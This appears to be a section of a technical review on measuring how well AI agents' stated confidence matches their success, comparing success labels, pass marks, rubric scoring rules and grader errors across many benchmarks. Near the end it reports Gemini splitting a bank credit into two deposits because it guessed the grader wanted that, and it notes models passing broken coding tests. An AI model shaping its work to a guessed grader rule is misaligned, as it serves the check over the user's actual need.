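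Overconfidence of this kind is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained predictor on up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks, which mostly had questions with a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656. The trained predictor cut this to 0.031, but raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from lowering the estimates on a test where success was rare, rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

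Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2024 to 2026. They ran 15 models five times on each GAIA task and on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors in them. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

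Oh and colleagues used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and ran each of its 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once. They again labelled each run as a success or failure at the end. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about half the tasks in both domains, while Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 45% of the retail tasks and 96.5% of the telecom tasks, failing only four of the latter. Each of those four failures accounts for a quarter of the telecom AUROC, so one failed run with an unusually high or low confidence could move it by up to 0.25. Kimi's telecom AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 are therefore weak evidence about any of the three estimators.

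### Training on the final outcome

Hathidara also used complete success as the label, but for training. The confidence stated at each step was compared with the run's final outcome. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, training a small Qwen model this way cut its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. The share of tasks it completed stayed at about 20%.

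Giving every step in a run the same label changes the success rate the estimates have to match. Successful runs were much shorter than failed ones, so although about 20% of runs succeeded, only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. Always reporting 5% confidence would give a Brier score of roughly 0.05, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The paper acknowledges that much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rare success was.

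Its better evidence comes from the first three steps of each run, where the AUROC rose after training from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share from successful runs was 49% before training and 56% to 66% afterwards.

The same paper used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. WebShop gives each purchase a reward between 0 and 1, based on how many of the requested features the product has and whether it is within the price limit. A shirt with the right fabric, fit and price but the wrong colour would get partial credit. Hathidara replaced this reward with a "binary won reward" but gives no cut-off for winning. WebShop's usual success rate counts only purchases that earn the full reward of 1, so the shirt would count as a failure.

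The missing cut-off matters because the agent rarely won in the live shop. It won 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% afterwards, and only two or three test tasks had both a win and a loss. The paper concludes that this was too little evidence to show whether the agent could tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Without the cut-off or the original rewards, a reader cannot tell whether the agent usually bought something close to the request or something useless. The paper also reports WebShop results that count wins differently, and it warns against comparing the two sets.

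### Arguments for complete success

Complete success either happens or it doesn't, so an agent can assign it a probability directly, and anyone with enough runs can check the agent's estimates by counting successes. AUROC also works unmodified.

Another advantage of complete success is that it does not depend on how the evaluator weights or divides the requirements. Suppose a slide deck meets four of five equally weighted requirements and fails the one about the title. It scores 0.8 and passes at t = 0.8. If the evaluator splits the title requirement into separate checks for wording and colour, and the deck fails both, the same deck scores 4/6, or 0.67, and no longer passes. Under complete success it fails either way, because a score of 1 requires every check to pass, regardless of the number of checks or their positive weights.

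Partial work can also be worth less than its score. An agent that cancels a customer's old flight but fails to book the new one has done half the job but left the customer worse off than before.

Complete success still depends on which requirements the grader checks. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical booking agent that makes the right change for a genuine customer but skips the mandatory identity check. The final database is correct, so a grader that checks only the database would count the task as a success. An agent that reported low confidence because it had skipped the identity check would then look underconfident.

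### Near misses and rare successes

The main argument against requiring complete success is that a near miss gets the same label as no attempt. In one coding task that Kaddour and colleagues describe, a book catalogue had to show an additional identifier. The agent's fix added the identifier to the data the program fetched, but not to the code that prepared the output. An ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs found the gap and gave it 25%. The fix got a 0, the same label an empty file would have got. That label can show that the second reviewer's estimate was better, but not that the fix was half finished.

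The label also ignores how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One fails by putting a file in the wrong folder, while the other's failures sometimes permanently delete shared documents. Both would look perfectly calibrated if they always reported a confidence of 0.8. More generally, Oh and colleagues object that predicting only the final failure "collapses a rich, structured problem-solving process" into one judgement and discards information that people could act on.

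Defenders of the label can reply that a catalogue that doesn't show the identifier is broken, however close the fix came, and that an evaluator who scores by complete success can still record whether each requirement was met. This defence is good when someone needs a finished product, but less convincing when a person will take over the agent's work and wants to know how much remains.

When few runs succeed, a confidence estimate can score well without distinguishing successes from failures. In the live WebShop test before training, 0.9% of runs succeeded, so a constant estimate of 0 would have an ECE and a Brier score of only about 0.009. Its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, but AUROC itself becomes unreliable when there are few successes. On the 110 browser tasks of Gill and colleagues, for example, a success rate below 3% means at most three successes.

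More runs help, but the number needed grows quickly as the success rate falls. An evaluator who wants about 30 successes needs 100 runs if 30% succeed and 1,000 if 3% do. Easier tasks would also produce more successes, but an estimator that works on easy tasks may not work on hard ones. Lowering the pass mark produces more passes from the same runs, but it tests a different claim. If the agent estimated its chance of complete success, the evaluator has to ask it for a new estimate for the lower mark.

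### Runs that end without an answer

Agents usually have a limit on steps or time, and some runs reach it before the agent submits anything. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B was given 300 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring information from several documents. It could take up to six steps, each a search or a final answer, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Twelve runs never produced an answer. The researchers counted them as failures and noted that this may make the success and failure labels less accurate.

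The agent succeeded in 197 of 300 runs, or 65.7%, counting the 12 that gave no answer. Without those 12, the rate is 197 of 288, or 68.4%. The first rate applies if the agent estimates the chance that it will give a correct answer, because a run with no answer is then a failure. The second applies if the agent estimates the chance that its answer will be correct, assuming it gives one. A run with no answer doesn't test that estimate, so the evaluator should leave it out. The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of runs that gave an answer (0.96 × 0.684 = 0.657).

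The difference is only 2.7 percentage points overall, but the effect is concentrated at the end of the runs. Runs without an answer continue to the limit, so all twelve must be among the 15 runs that reached the sixth step. Two of those 15 succeeded (13%), while the average confidence at that step was about 45%. This 32-point gap was the largest overconfidence at any step. Without the twelve runs, only three would remain, two of them successful, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how the evaluator labels missing answers.

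The broader finding that agents become overconfident late in a run has support beyond these twelve runs. Lin and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. In the last ten steps, its confidence exceeded the success rate by 42 points. The ALFWorld simulator can check whether the agent has reached the goal even if the agent never declares that it has finished.

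In such a test, the agent succeeds only if it completes the task within 50 steps, so the limit can decide the outcome. The researchers measured progress by the number of steps an expert planner would still need. In runs where a mistake increased this number, the agent recovered the lost progress about 60% of the time but completed the task only 10% of the time. The researchers attribute many of these failures to the steps spent undoing the mistake.

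The number of steps already taken also predicted the outcome better than the agent's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53. An agent that expects to solve the task eventually may be right and still get a 0, so the request for confidence should state the limit.

### Broken tools

When a tool failure stops a run, the right label depends on whether the tool is part of the agent's task or part of the evaluator's equipment. If a booking system sometimes goes down in real use, a confidence estimate for the booking should allow for that, and a run stopped by such an outage should count as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts to test whether agents could recover. But when the connection to the language model failed temporarily, their software retried up to three times, because such a fault interrupts the experiment and provides little information about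 the agent.

Leaving out interrupted runs can bias the results if the interruptions are related to success. In a second ALFWorld test, with the model Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues scheduled 512 runs in 16 groups of 32. The software abandoned a whole group whenever the planner that measured progress took more than 120 seconds, which happened three times and removed 96 runs. The researchers warn that the remaining runs may underrepresent situations that are difficult for the planner.

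An evaluator can calculate how much the missing runs could change the success rate. About 132 of the 416 remaining runs succeeded (31.7%). If all 96 missing runs had failed, the success rate would have been 26% (132/512), and if all had succeeded, 45% (228/512). Even in these extreme cases, the agent would still be badly overconfident late in its runs, where its confidence exceeded the success rate by 83 points.

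### Impossible tasks

Some tasks cannot be done, or should not be. If a customer asks for a refund that an airline's rules forbid, the agent should decline. A grader that compares databases can give a 1 for declining by using the unchanged database as its target, but an agent that crashes before doing anything may get a 1 too. A coding benchmark has the opposite problem if the requested change is impossible, because no fix can pass the tests and an agent that correctly explains this gets a 0.

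The confidence request must specify which outcome counts as success. Suppose the agent recognizes that the refund is forbidden and reports a 0.05 chance of success, meaning the chance that it will issue the refund. If declining is labeled 0, the squared error is 0.0025. If declining is labeled 1 because it was the correct action, the squared error is 0.9025, even though the agent's judgement was right in both cases.

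An evaluator can avoid this by telling the agent that a justified refusal counts as success. The evaluator can also ask separately whether the task is feasible, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* does, and score completion only on feasible tasks. Removing impossible tasks makes the labels cleaner, but the evaluation then no longer tests whether the agent becomes less confident when it should.

### Reasons for a pass mark below 1

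A pass mark below 1 needs a reason for treating runs just above it differently from runs just below it. One possible reason is the time it takes to repair the work. Suppose a person would need 60 minutes to make the slide deck from scratch. Checking the agent's deck takes 10 minutes, and fixing each unmet requirement takes another 20. A deck that meets three of five requirements takes 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 minutes to finish, which saves time, but one that meets only two takes 70 minutes. The pass mark should therefore be 0.6, and the confidence estimate becomes the chance that using the agent saves time.

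In general, let W be the time needed to do the work from scratch, I the time needed to check the agent's version, and R the time needed to repair a version that meets no requirements. If repair time falls in proportion to the completion score s, the agent's version saves time when

I + (1 − s)R < W, or s > 1 − (W − I)/R

In the example this gives s > 1 − 50/100 = 0.5, and the next possible score is 0.6. The formula assumes that every requirement takes equally long to fix, which is often false. An evaluator who knows the repair times can use them directly.

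Human performance can supply a pass mark when a task has no natural point of completion. OpenAI researchers built MLE-bench from 75 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's leaderboard, and the benchmark's main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, also uses a threshold for each task to convert continuous scores into passes and failures.

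A pass mark such as a Kaggle medal has a clear meaning, but its difficulty can vary. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 40% of a competition with fewer than 250 teams, but in the top 10% of one with at least 1,000. An agent estimating its chance of a medal therefore has to judge the competition as well as its own work.

A pass mark also treats requirements of equal weight as interchangeable, even when one of them is essential. At t = 0.8, a deck with the wrong client's name on every slide passes if everything else is right. The evaluator can make the name mandatory and apply the pass mark to the other requirements. Passing is still a definite event, and the agent can estimate its probability if the request includes the rule.

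The evaluator should fix the pass mark before looking at the confidence estimates. Suppose an agent reports 0.7 on each of 100 runs. Ten runs meet all five requirements, 40 meet at least four and 70 meet at least three. The ECE is 0.6 with a pass mark of 1 (all five requirements), 0.3 with a pass mark of 0.8 (four) and 0 with a pass mark of 0.6 (three). An evaluator who chose the pass mark after seeing these results could present the same agent as badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated.

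## Credit for milestones and rubric items

So far the completion score has been the share of a task's requirements that a run meets. Many benchmarks calculate it differently. A grader judges separate items, which may be requirements of the finished work, milestones along the way or criteria in a rubric, and a formula combines these judgements into one number. Two evaluators who agree on every item can still score the same run differently if their formulas differ.

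### Five ways to combine the same items

Let c be 1 for an item that passes and 0 for one that fails. The simplest score for n items is the equal share:

s = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A weighted share allows some items to count for more than others. Each item has a positive weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

A gate sets the score to zero if an essential item fails. The score is g times the share, where g is 1 if every essential item passes and 0 otherwise. A bonus holds back a part b of the score for complete success:

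s = (1 − b) × share + b × (1 if every item passes, otherwise 0)

An evaluator can also group items into checkpoints and count a checkpoint only if all its items pass. The score is then the share of checkpoints passed.

Suppose a slide deck meets four of five requirements and fails the one about the title. The table shows its score under each rule.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.8 |
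| Weighted share, with the title worth 0.4 and the others 0.15 each | 0.6 |
| Two checkpoints, one of which includes the title | 0.5 |
| Bonus, with half the score held back for complete success | 0.4 |
| Equal share with a gate on the title | 0 |

If the agent reported 0.8 as its expected completion score, that confidence would look exactly right under the first rule and far too high under the last.

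### Two early scoring rules

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a "progress rate" for nine kinds of agent task, including household simulations, games and web shopping. They divided most tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. With K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

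r(t) = highest value so far of (subgoals matched ÷ K)

When a task had no clear subgoals, Ma and colleagues measured how closely the current state matched the goal, for example by comparing the cells of two spreadsheets.

Ma and colleagues wanted a measure that could distinguish between weak models, most of which almost never finished a task. Llama2-13b succeeded on 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b on 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures sometimes ranked models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). They explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action in tasks that involved tools.

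Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, used a bonus. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a number of points that depends on their importance. The partial score is

s = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the run passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

A run that earns 80% of the points scores 0.4, and no run can score between 0.5 and 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Under the formula, these figures imply that its runs earned about 48% of the points on average, and its unfinished runs about 26%.

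The bonus makes full completion stand out, but it also makes the score harder to compare with the agent's confidence. The expected score is half the expected share of points plus half the chance of complete success. With five equally weighted requirements, the steady agent, which always misses one, scores 0.4, while the all-or-nothing agent, which meets all five 80% of the time and none otherwise, averages 0.8. Both agents would be correct to predict an 80% share of points on average, but that prediction is twice the steady agent's score.

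### Four scores for the same runs

Gill and colleagues avoid relying on one rule by reporting four. Their benchmark, KNOWS, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into separate checks, about 25 per task on average. Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j has Sⱼ checks, of which kⱼ pass. The four scores, from all-or-nothing to a simple count, are:

- Success rate: 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0.
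- Average successful checkpoints: the share of checkpoints in which kⱼ = Sⱼ.
- Average checkpoint fraction: (1/C) × Σ kⱼ/Sⱼ.
- Step fraction: Σ kⱼ ÷ Σ Sⱼ.

One of their tasks asks for a presentation on the history of video games for a school class. It has four checkpoints with a total of 22 checks. Consider an invented run that does well on the text but puts most of the images in the wrong place:

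| Checkpoint | Checks passed | Fraction | All passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | No |
| Content slides | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | No |
| Summary slide | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Images on content slides | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | No |

The success rate is 0 because the run failed some checks. One checkpoint of four is complete, so the second score is 0.25. The average of the four fractions is 0.74, and the step fraction is 17/22, or 0.77. Small errors on the title and content slides remove all credit for two checkpoints under the second score but lower the last two scores only slightly.

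For any run, the success rate is at most the share of successful checkpoints, which is at most the average checkpoint fraction. The step fraction can be higher or lower than the average checkpoint fraction because it gives more weight to checkpoints with more checks.

The table shows average scores, in percent, for three of the agents that Gill and colleagues tested. Comet is Perplexity's browser, here running Claude Opus 4.7. The other two agents used an open-source browser setup.

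| Agent | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |

Comet fully succeeded on three tasks, all of which asked for a text document. It never fully succeeded on a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Its step fraction is lower than its checkpoint fraction, so it tended to do worse on checkpoints with more checks.

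The ranking of the other two agents depends on the score. GPT-5.5 completed more checkpoints, but Claude passed slightly more checks. The two agents differ by about one percentage point in each of the last two columns, so chance could explain that part of the reversal.

High partial scores did not guarantee usable work. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59, but its share of successful checkpoints was only 0.14, and Gill and colleagues describe it as a visual mess that nobody could use. This is partly because checks of layout and images make up 14% of all checks in the benchmark, so an agent can fail most of them and still get a high step fraction from facts, text and formatting.

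### Trees with critical items

Some benchmarks arrange items in a tree. The lowest level contains simple checks, and each higher item gets its score from the items below it. Authors can mark an item as critical, but the consequences of failing one differ between benchmarks.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses trees to grade long web searches. In one of its 130 tasks, an agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so exceeding it brings the whole score to zero, while each piece of furniture earns partial credit. The score of an item is:

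- 0 if any critical item directly below it scores less than 1;
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical items directly below it;
- 1 if there are only critical items below it and all of them pass.

The critical items act as a gate and add nothing to the average. Some items must also pass in sequence. For example, an agent that has to find a paper and then its first author's email address fails both items if it picks the wrong paper.

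Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, adapted this design for 120 PowerPoint tasks. They objected that the gate often gives 0 to an agent that has made real progress. Their rule starts from the average of the critical items and subtracts a penalty of up to 0.3 for failures on the non-critical ones:

s = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))

If the items are all of one kind, the score is their plain average.

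Suppose a slide deck has three critical requirements (all slides present, sources cited and the client's name correct) and two non-critical ones (title colour and a suitable image). An agent omits the sources and picks a poor image. Its critical average is 2/3 and its non-critical average is 1/2, so the second rule gives 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.52. The first rule gives 0. The table adds two later stages of the same deck.

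| Requirements met | *Mind2Web 2* | Gandhi and colleagues | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two critical, one non-critical | 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Three critical, one non-critical | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the sources raises the score by 0.50 under one rule and by 0.33 under the other. If the deck met all three critical requirements but neither of the other two, the gap would be wider, at 0 versus 0.70.

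This comparison is somewhat unfair to *Mind2Web 2*, which uses "critical" differently. In its furniture task, the non-critical items make up the main work, and the critical item is a condition the work must meet to be worth having. A rubric author who followed that practice might mark only the client's name as critical. The first deck would then pass the gate and get credit for two of the other four requirements, or 0.5. The choice of which items to label critical can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

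The two studies had similar average scores but different rates of full success. OpenAI Deep Research, the best system in *Mind2Web 2*, averaged 0.54 and fully succeeded on 28% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 0.57 on the PowerPoint tasks and fully succeeded on 45%. If m is the mean score and p is the full success rate, unfinished runs average (m − p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.36 for Deep Research and 0.22 for Claude. The studies used different tasks as well as different scoring rules, so the rules are not the only cause of this gap.

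### Whether the ranking changes

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work. In 25 tasks, the agent worked without further instructions. In another 25, a simulated employee answered questions and changed the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. The reward for the first group is a weighted share of rubric items, with two gates: the agent must make the right main decision and complete the required actions. The reward for the second group is the average of a rubric score and a share of automatic checks, also with gates.

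In both groups, two models change places between mean reward and full passes:

| Model | Mean reward | Full passes of 200 | Partial rewards | Zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, no further instructions | 0.513 | 77 | 28 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no further instructions | 0.438 | 84 | 4 | 112 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with simulated employee | 0.510 | 73 | 31 | 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with simulated employee | 0.439 | 85 | 3 | 112 |

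Gemini has the higher mean reward because it has many more near misses. In the first group, its 200 attempts earned 102.6 points, 77 of them from full passes. The other 25.6 points came from 28 partial attempts, an average of about 0.91 each. Claude's four partial attempts averaged about 0.9. Partial credit here mostly goes to attempts that met the essential requirements and missed something minor, because the gates give 0 to everything else.

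The gates also hide some progress. Across the four models, agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts in the first group but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them. Those 173 attempts received the same reward as attempts with the wrong decision.

The reversals are not strong evidence about which model is better, because each group has only 25 tasks. In the first group, the 95% interval for mean reward is 0.36 to 0.66 for Gemini and 0.28 to 0.60 for Claude. But the observed scores do reverse in these 400 attempts, entirely because the two measures treat partial work differently.

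Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found much more stable rankings. Their 97 tasks simulate quality-improvement projects in industry, where an agent has to analyse data and stop or change course if an important check fails. Their reward has four components, each between 0 and 1: the share of required analyses the agent ran, the precision of its choice of analyses, the accuracy of its numbers, and the share of correct decisions about whether to continue. The formula is

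reward = harmonic mean of the four × (1 − misuse) × integrity

Misuse measures violations of statistical assumptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrity is 0 if the agent read data it was not allowed to see and 1 otherwise. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the four reciprocals, so one low component lowers it sharply.

Peng and colleagues recalculated the rewards of 13 models with ten other formulas, including the ordinary average, the minimum of the four components and versions without a penalty. The top three models were the same under all ten formulas, and no model moved more than two places. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When they scored only the decisions about whether to continue, the correlation fell to 0.90 and one model fell out of the top three.

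These results do not contradict the banking study, because the ten formulas combine nearly the same components and none counts only complete success. The misuse penalty was also zero in 81% of trials, so changing it could not have much effect. Nine of the 13 models had mean rewards between 0.54 and 0.61, so wide gaps between the models do not explain the stability.

Even when the ranking of models is stable, the scores of single runs may not be. In one run, GPT-6 Astra found that the inspectors in a factory were still unreliable but analysed their data anyway. The run's four component scores were 1, 0.333, 1 and 0.5. Their harmonic mean is 4/(1 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.57, their ordinary average is 0.71, and their minimum is 0.33. An evaluator who only wants to rank models could use any of these, but a confidence estimate of 0.7 would look accurate under the ordinary average and much too high under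 the minimum.

If one run passes every item that another passes and at least one more, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. If each run passes an item that the other fails, which one scores higher depends on the weights.

### Reading the score as a probability or a value

A weighted share of passed items equals the probability that an item drawn at random passed, if each item's weight is its chance of being drawn. Users rarely want to know this probability. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the work has an 80% chance of being right, or that it is worth 80% of the finished product. Four common features of milestones and rubrics make these readings unreliable.

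Early milestones are often easy. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) has 300 browser tasks with rubrics that cover both the agent's actions and the final outcome. In one task, the agent has to read about a client meeting in a chat and record the new date in a file. The four rubric items are that the agent viewed the chat, typed the right name for a new file, wrote the right date in the file and left the file in the right place. If the items count equally, an agent that opens the chat, types the name and gives up would score 0.5 without creating the file.

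Credit for easy steps can also make very different agents score alike. On the shopping tasks in the study by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 had a progress rate of 76.5% and Lemur-70b had 71.8%, but GPT-4 bought exactly the right product in 39.0% of its runs and Lemur-70b in only 11.6%. Choosing a roughly suitable product probably earned most of the credit, so the progress rate was a poor measure of how well each agent did the hard part of the task.

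Milestones also depend on one another. Kerboua and colleagues count an item as failed if it depends on another item that failed. This prevents credit for a later item that passed by accident, but it also makes one early mistake more expensive. Suppose five items form a chain and a grader who judged each one separately would pass it with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The expected equal share is 0.9. If an item also fails whenever an earlier one has failed, the expected share becomes

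(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) / 5 = 0.74

The agent does the same work in both cases and has the same 0.59 chance of complete success, but its expected partial score falls by 0.16 because of how the grader treats dependent items.

Dependence between checks can have a similar effect without an explicit rule. In the browser tasks of Gill and colleagues, some checks failed because the slide or table they referred to was missing. Of Comet's 124 failures on one type of structural check, 84 came from a single original task, in which it produced a deck without the requested structure. These failures count as 84 errors in the total, but they may come from only a few mistakes.

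Progress can be lost before the run ends. The progress rate of Ma and colleagues keeps the highest value reached, so it never falls. If an agent cleans the egg and then throws it in the bin, its progress rate stays at 0.75. This shows how far an agent can get, but not what state the task is in at the end. An agent that honestly reports that little of the task is now done would look underconfident when compared with its progress rate.

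Gandhi and colleagues instead compare only the original PowerPoint file with the final one, so an edit that the agent later reverses earns no credit. They also penalise unnecessary changes. But if these changes are non-critical in a rubric, the penalty cannot exceed 0.3, so an agent that makes the requested edit and damages every other slide could still score 0.7, although the user might have preferred that it had done nothing.

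The fourth feature is that someone has to decide where one item ends and the next begins. In the video-games task, the content slides and their images are separate checkpoints. Another author could reasonably have combined them into one checkpoint with 12 checks, of which the invented run passed eight. The average checkpoint fraction would then rise from 0.74 to (0.83 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.83, and the share of successful checkpoints from 0.25 to 0.33. The step fraction would stay at 0.77, but it would change if an author split or merged the checks themselves.

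If authors are free to choose the weights, they can give any partly successful run any score between 0 and 1 by changing how much of the total weight they put on the items that passed. In practice they have reasons for their choices, but these reasons do not determine exact numbers. Xu and colleagues set points by importance. Ma and colleagues rewrote the subgoals of one existing benchmark because the originals were too few and too unevenly weighted. An evaluator who reviewed 15 rubrics for *Mind2Web 2* agreed with all of them but suggested changing how strictly two of them gave partial credit.

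Partial scores can still be useful measures of progress. Ma and colleagues' progress rates correlated above 0.95 with human ratings of progress on every type of task they checked. But a score can rise with those ratings without having a fixed relation to the chance of success or the value of the result.

### Predicting a score from a published rule

An evaluator could reply that the score doesn't need a natural meaning. Another teacher might divide a school exam's marks differently, but students can still predict their marks. If the evaluator fixes the items, weights and formula in advance, every run has a definite score, and the evaluator can test the agent's estimate against it. The confidence number then means the agent's expected score under that rule, which is clear even if the rule is partly arbitrary.

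An agent can predict its score more easily under some rules than others. For an equal or weighted share, it only has to average its chances of passing each item. With a gate, it also has to know how likely items are to fail together. Suppose each of five items has a 0.9 chance of passing, and one is a gate that sets the whole score to zero if it fails. If the items are independent, the expected score is 0.9 × (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.83. If they always pass or fail together, it is 0.9. All-or-nothing checkpoints also depend on how failures are related, because the agent has to estimate the chance that every item in a checkpoint passes.

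The agent also has to know the rule. In the browser tasks of Gill and colleagues, it sees the user's instruction but not the checks in the grading program. Asking such an agent for its expected step fraction would test how well it guesses the division into checks as well as how well it knows its own work. But if every item were published, developers could train agents on them. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the grading programs for 120 of its 130 tasks private to prevent this, and Rupawalla keeps the banking graders private for a similar reason.

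Agents sometimes try to guess the rule anyway. In a development run of the banking tasks, Gemini considered giving a customer one credit of $204. It then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one" and posted credits of $121 and $83. Either approach was acceptable, so the change did no harm, but Gemini made it to meet a requirement it had imagined. To get a prediction of the score without revealing the answers, an evaluator could publish the formula, the weights and the general type of each item, and keep the details of the checks private.

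Even a rule that the agent knows completely may be a poor guide to success. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, studied agents that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. Before a copy starts work, the parent agent writes a fixed list of weighted criteria for it. The score is the weighted share of the criteria met, or 0 if the copy did not complete its part. Without special training, the agents wrote criteria that did not match actual success well.

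Lyu and colleagues improved the criteria by running several attempts at the same subtask and training the agent to write rubrics that score verified successes above failures. If a better attempt scores a and a worse one scores b, the training loss is

max(0, δ − a + b)

where δ is the margin they want between the two. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give exactly the same loss as scores of 0.4 and 0.1, because only the difference matters. The training therefore teaches the agent to rank attempts at one subtask, and the same score can mean different things on two different subtasks.

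A fixed rule has the same limit when every task has its own rubric. The agent may correctly predict a score of 0.6 on two tasks, but one result might be nearly ready to use and the other worthless. An evaluator can reduce this problem by storing the result of every rubric item as well as the total, as Rupawalla does. Anyone with a different purpose can then calculate another score from the same runs, although the agent's confidence estimate will still be a prediction of the original score.

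## Errors by the grader

Every scoring rule assumes the grader's judgements are correct, but the grader can be wrong. It can pass a run that failed (a false accept) or fail a run that succeeded (a false reject). Both errors distort the evaluation of an agent's confidence, because the evaluator compares that confidence with the grader's verdict rather than the true outcome.

Automatic tests make both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject working fixes because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete fixes because they check too little of the requested feature. Software agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249, or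 34.1%, in a separate review.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

The audit weakens the evidence that agents are overconfident but does not overturn it. If 34 of the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used were broken, and the tests wrongly rejected a working fix on all 34, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would rise from 35% to 69%, still below its average confidence of 73%.

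### How well graders agree with people

Evaluators usually check a grader by asking people to judge a sample of the same work. Zhang and colleagues labelled runs with a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader, whose labels matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. Gill and colleagues asked an expert who had not written their grading programs to judge 100 individual checks, and the programs' results matched the expert's on 82%. On another 100 checks, all of which relied on a model's judgement, agreement was 89%.

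Agreement can be high for trivial reasons. On a benchmark where 3% of runs succeed, a grader that failed every run would be right 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own share of passes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, so the grader that marks everything as a fail would get 0.

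Gill and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for the 82% agreement, which implies a chance agreement of 0.5, since (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. For the model-judged checks, agreement was seven points higher, at 89%, but kappa rose only to 0.69 because one verdict was more common, which raised chance agreement to about 0.65.

These figures are for single checks, and each task has about 25. A run counts as a complete success only if it passes all of them. If each check independently had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a flawless run, that run would pass with probability 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. At 5% per check, the probability would be 0.28. Grading errors could therefore account for some of the very low success rates on these tasks. The share of checks passed is much less sensitive to these errors, since the same flawless run would average 0.98 or 0.95.

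### Errors unrelated to confidence

Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and b the false-reject rate, the share of successful runs that it fails. Suppose that both rates are the same at every level of confidence. Among runs with a given confidence, a share p truly succeed. The grader passes 1 − b of these and a of the rest, so the observed success rate is

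p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated estimator.

| Confidence and true success rate | Observed rate, 10% errors each way | Observed rate, 30% false rejects only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
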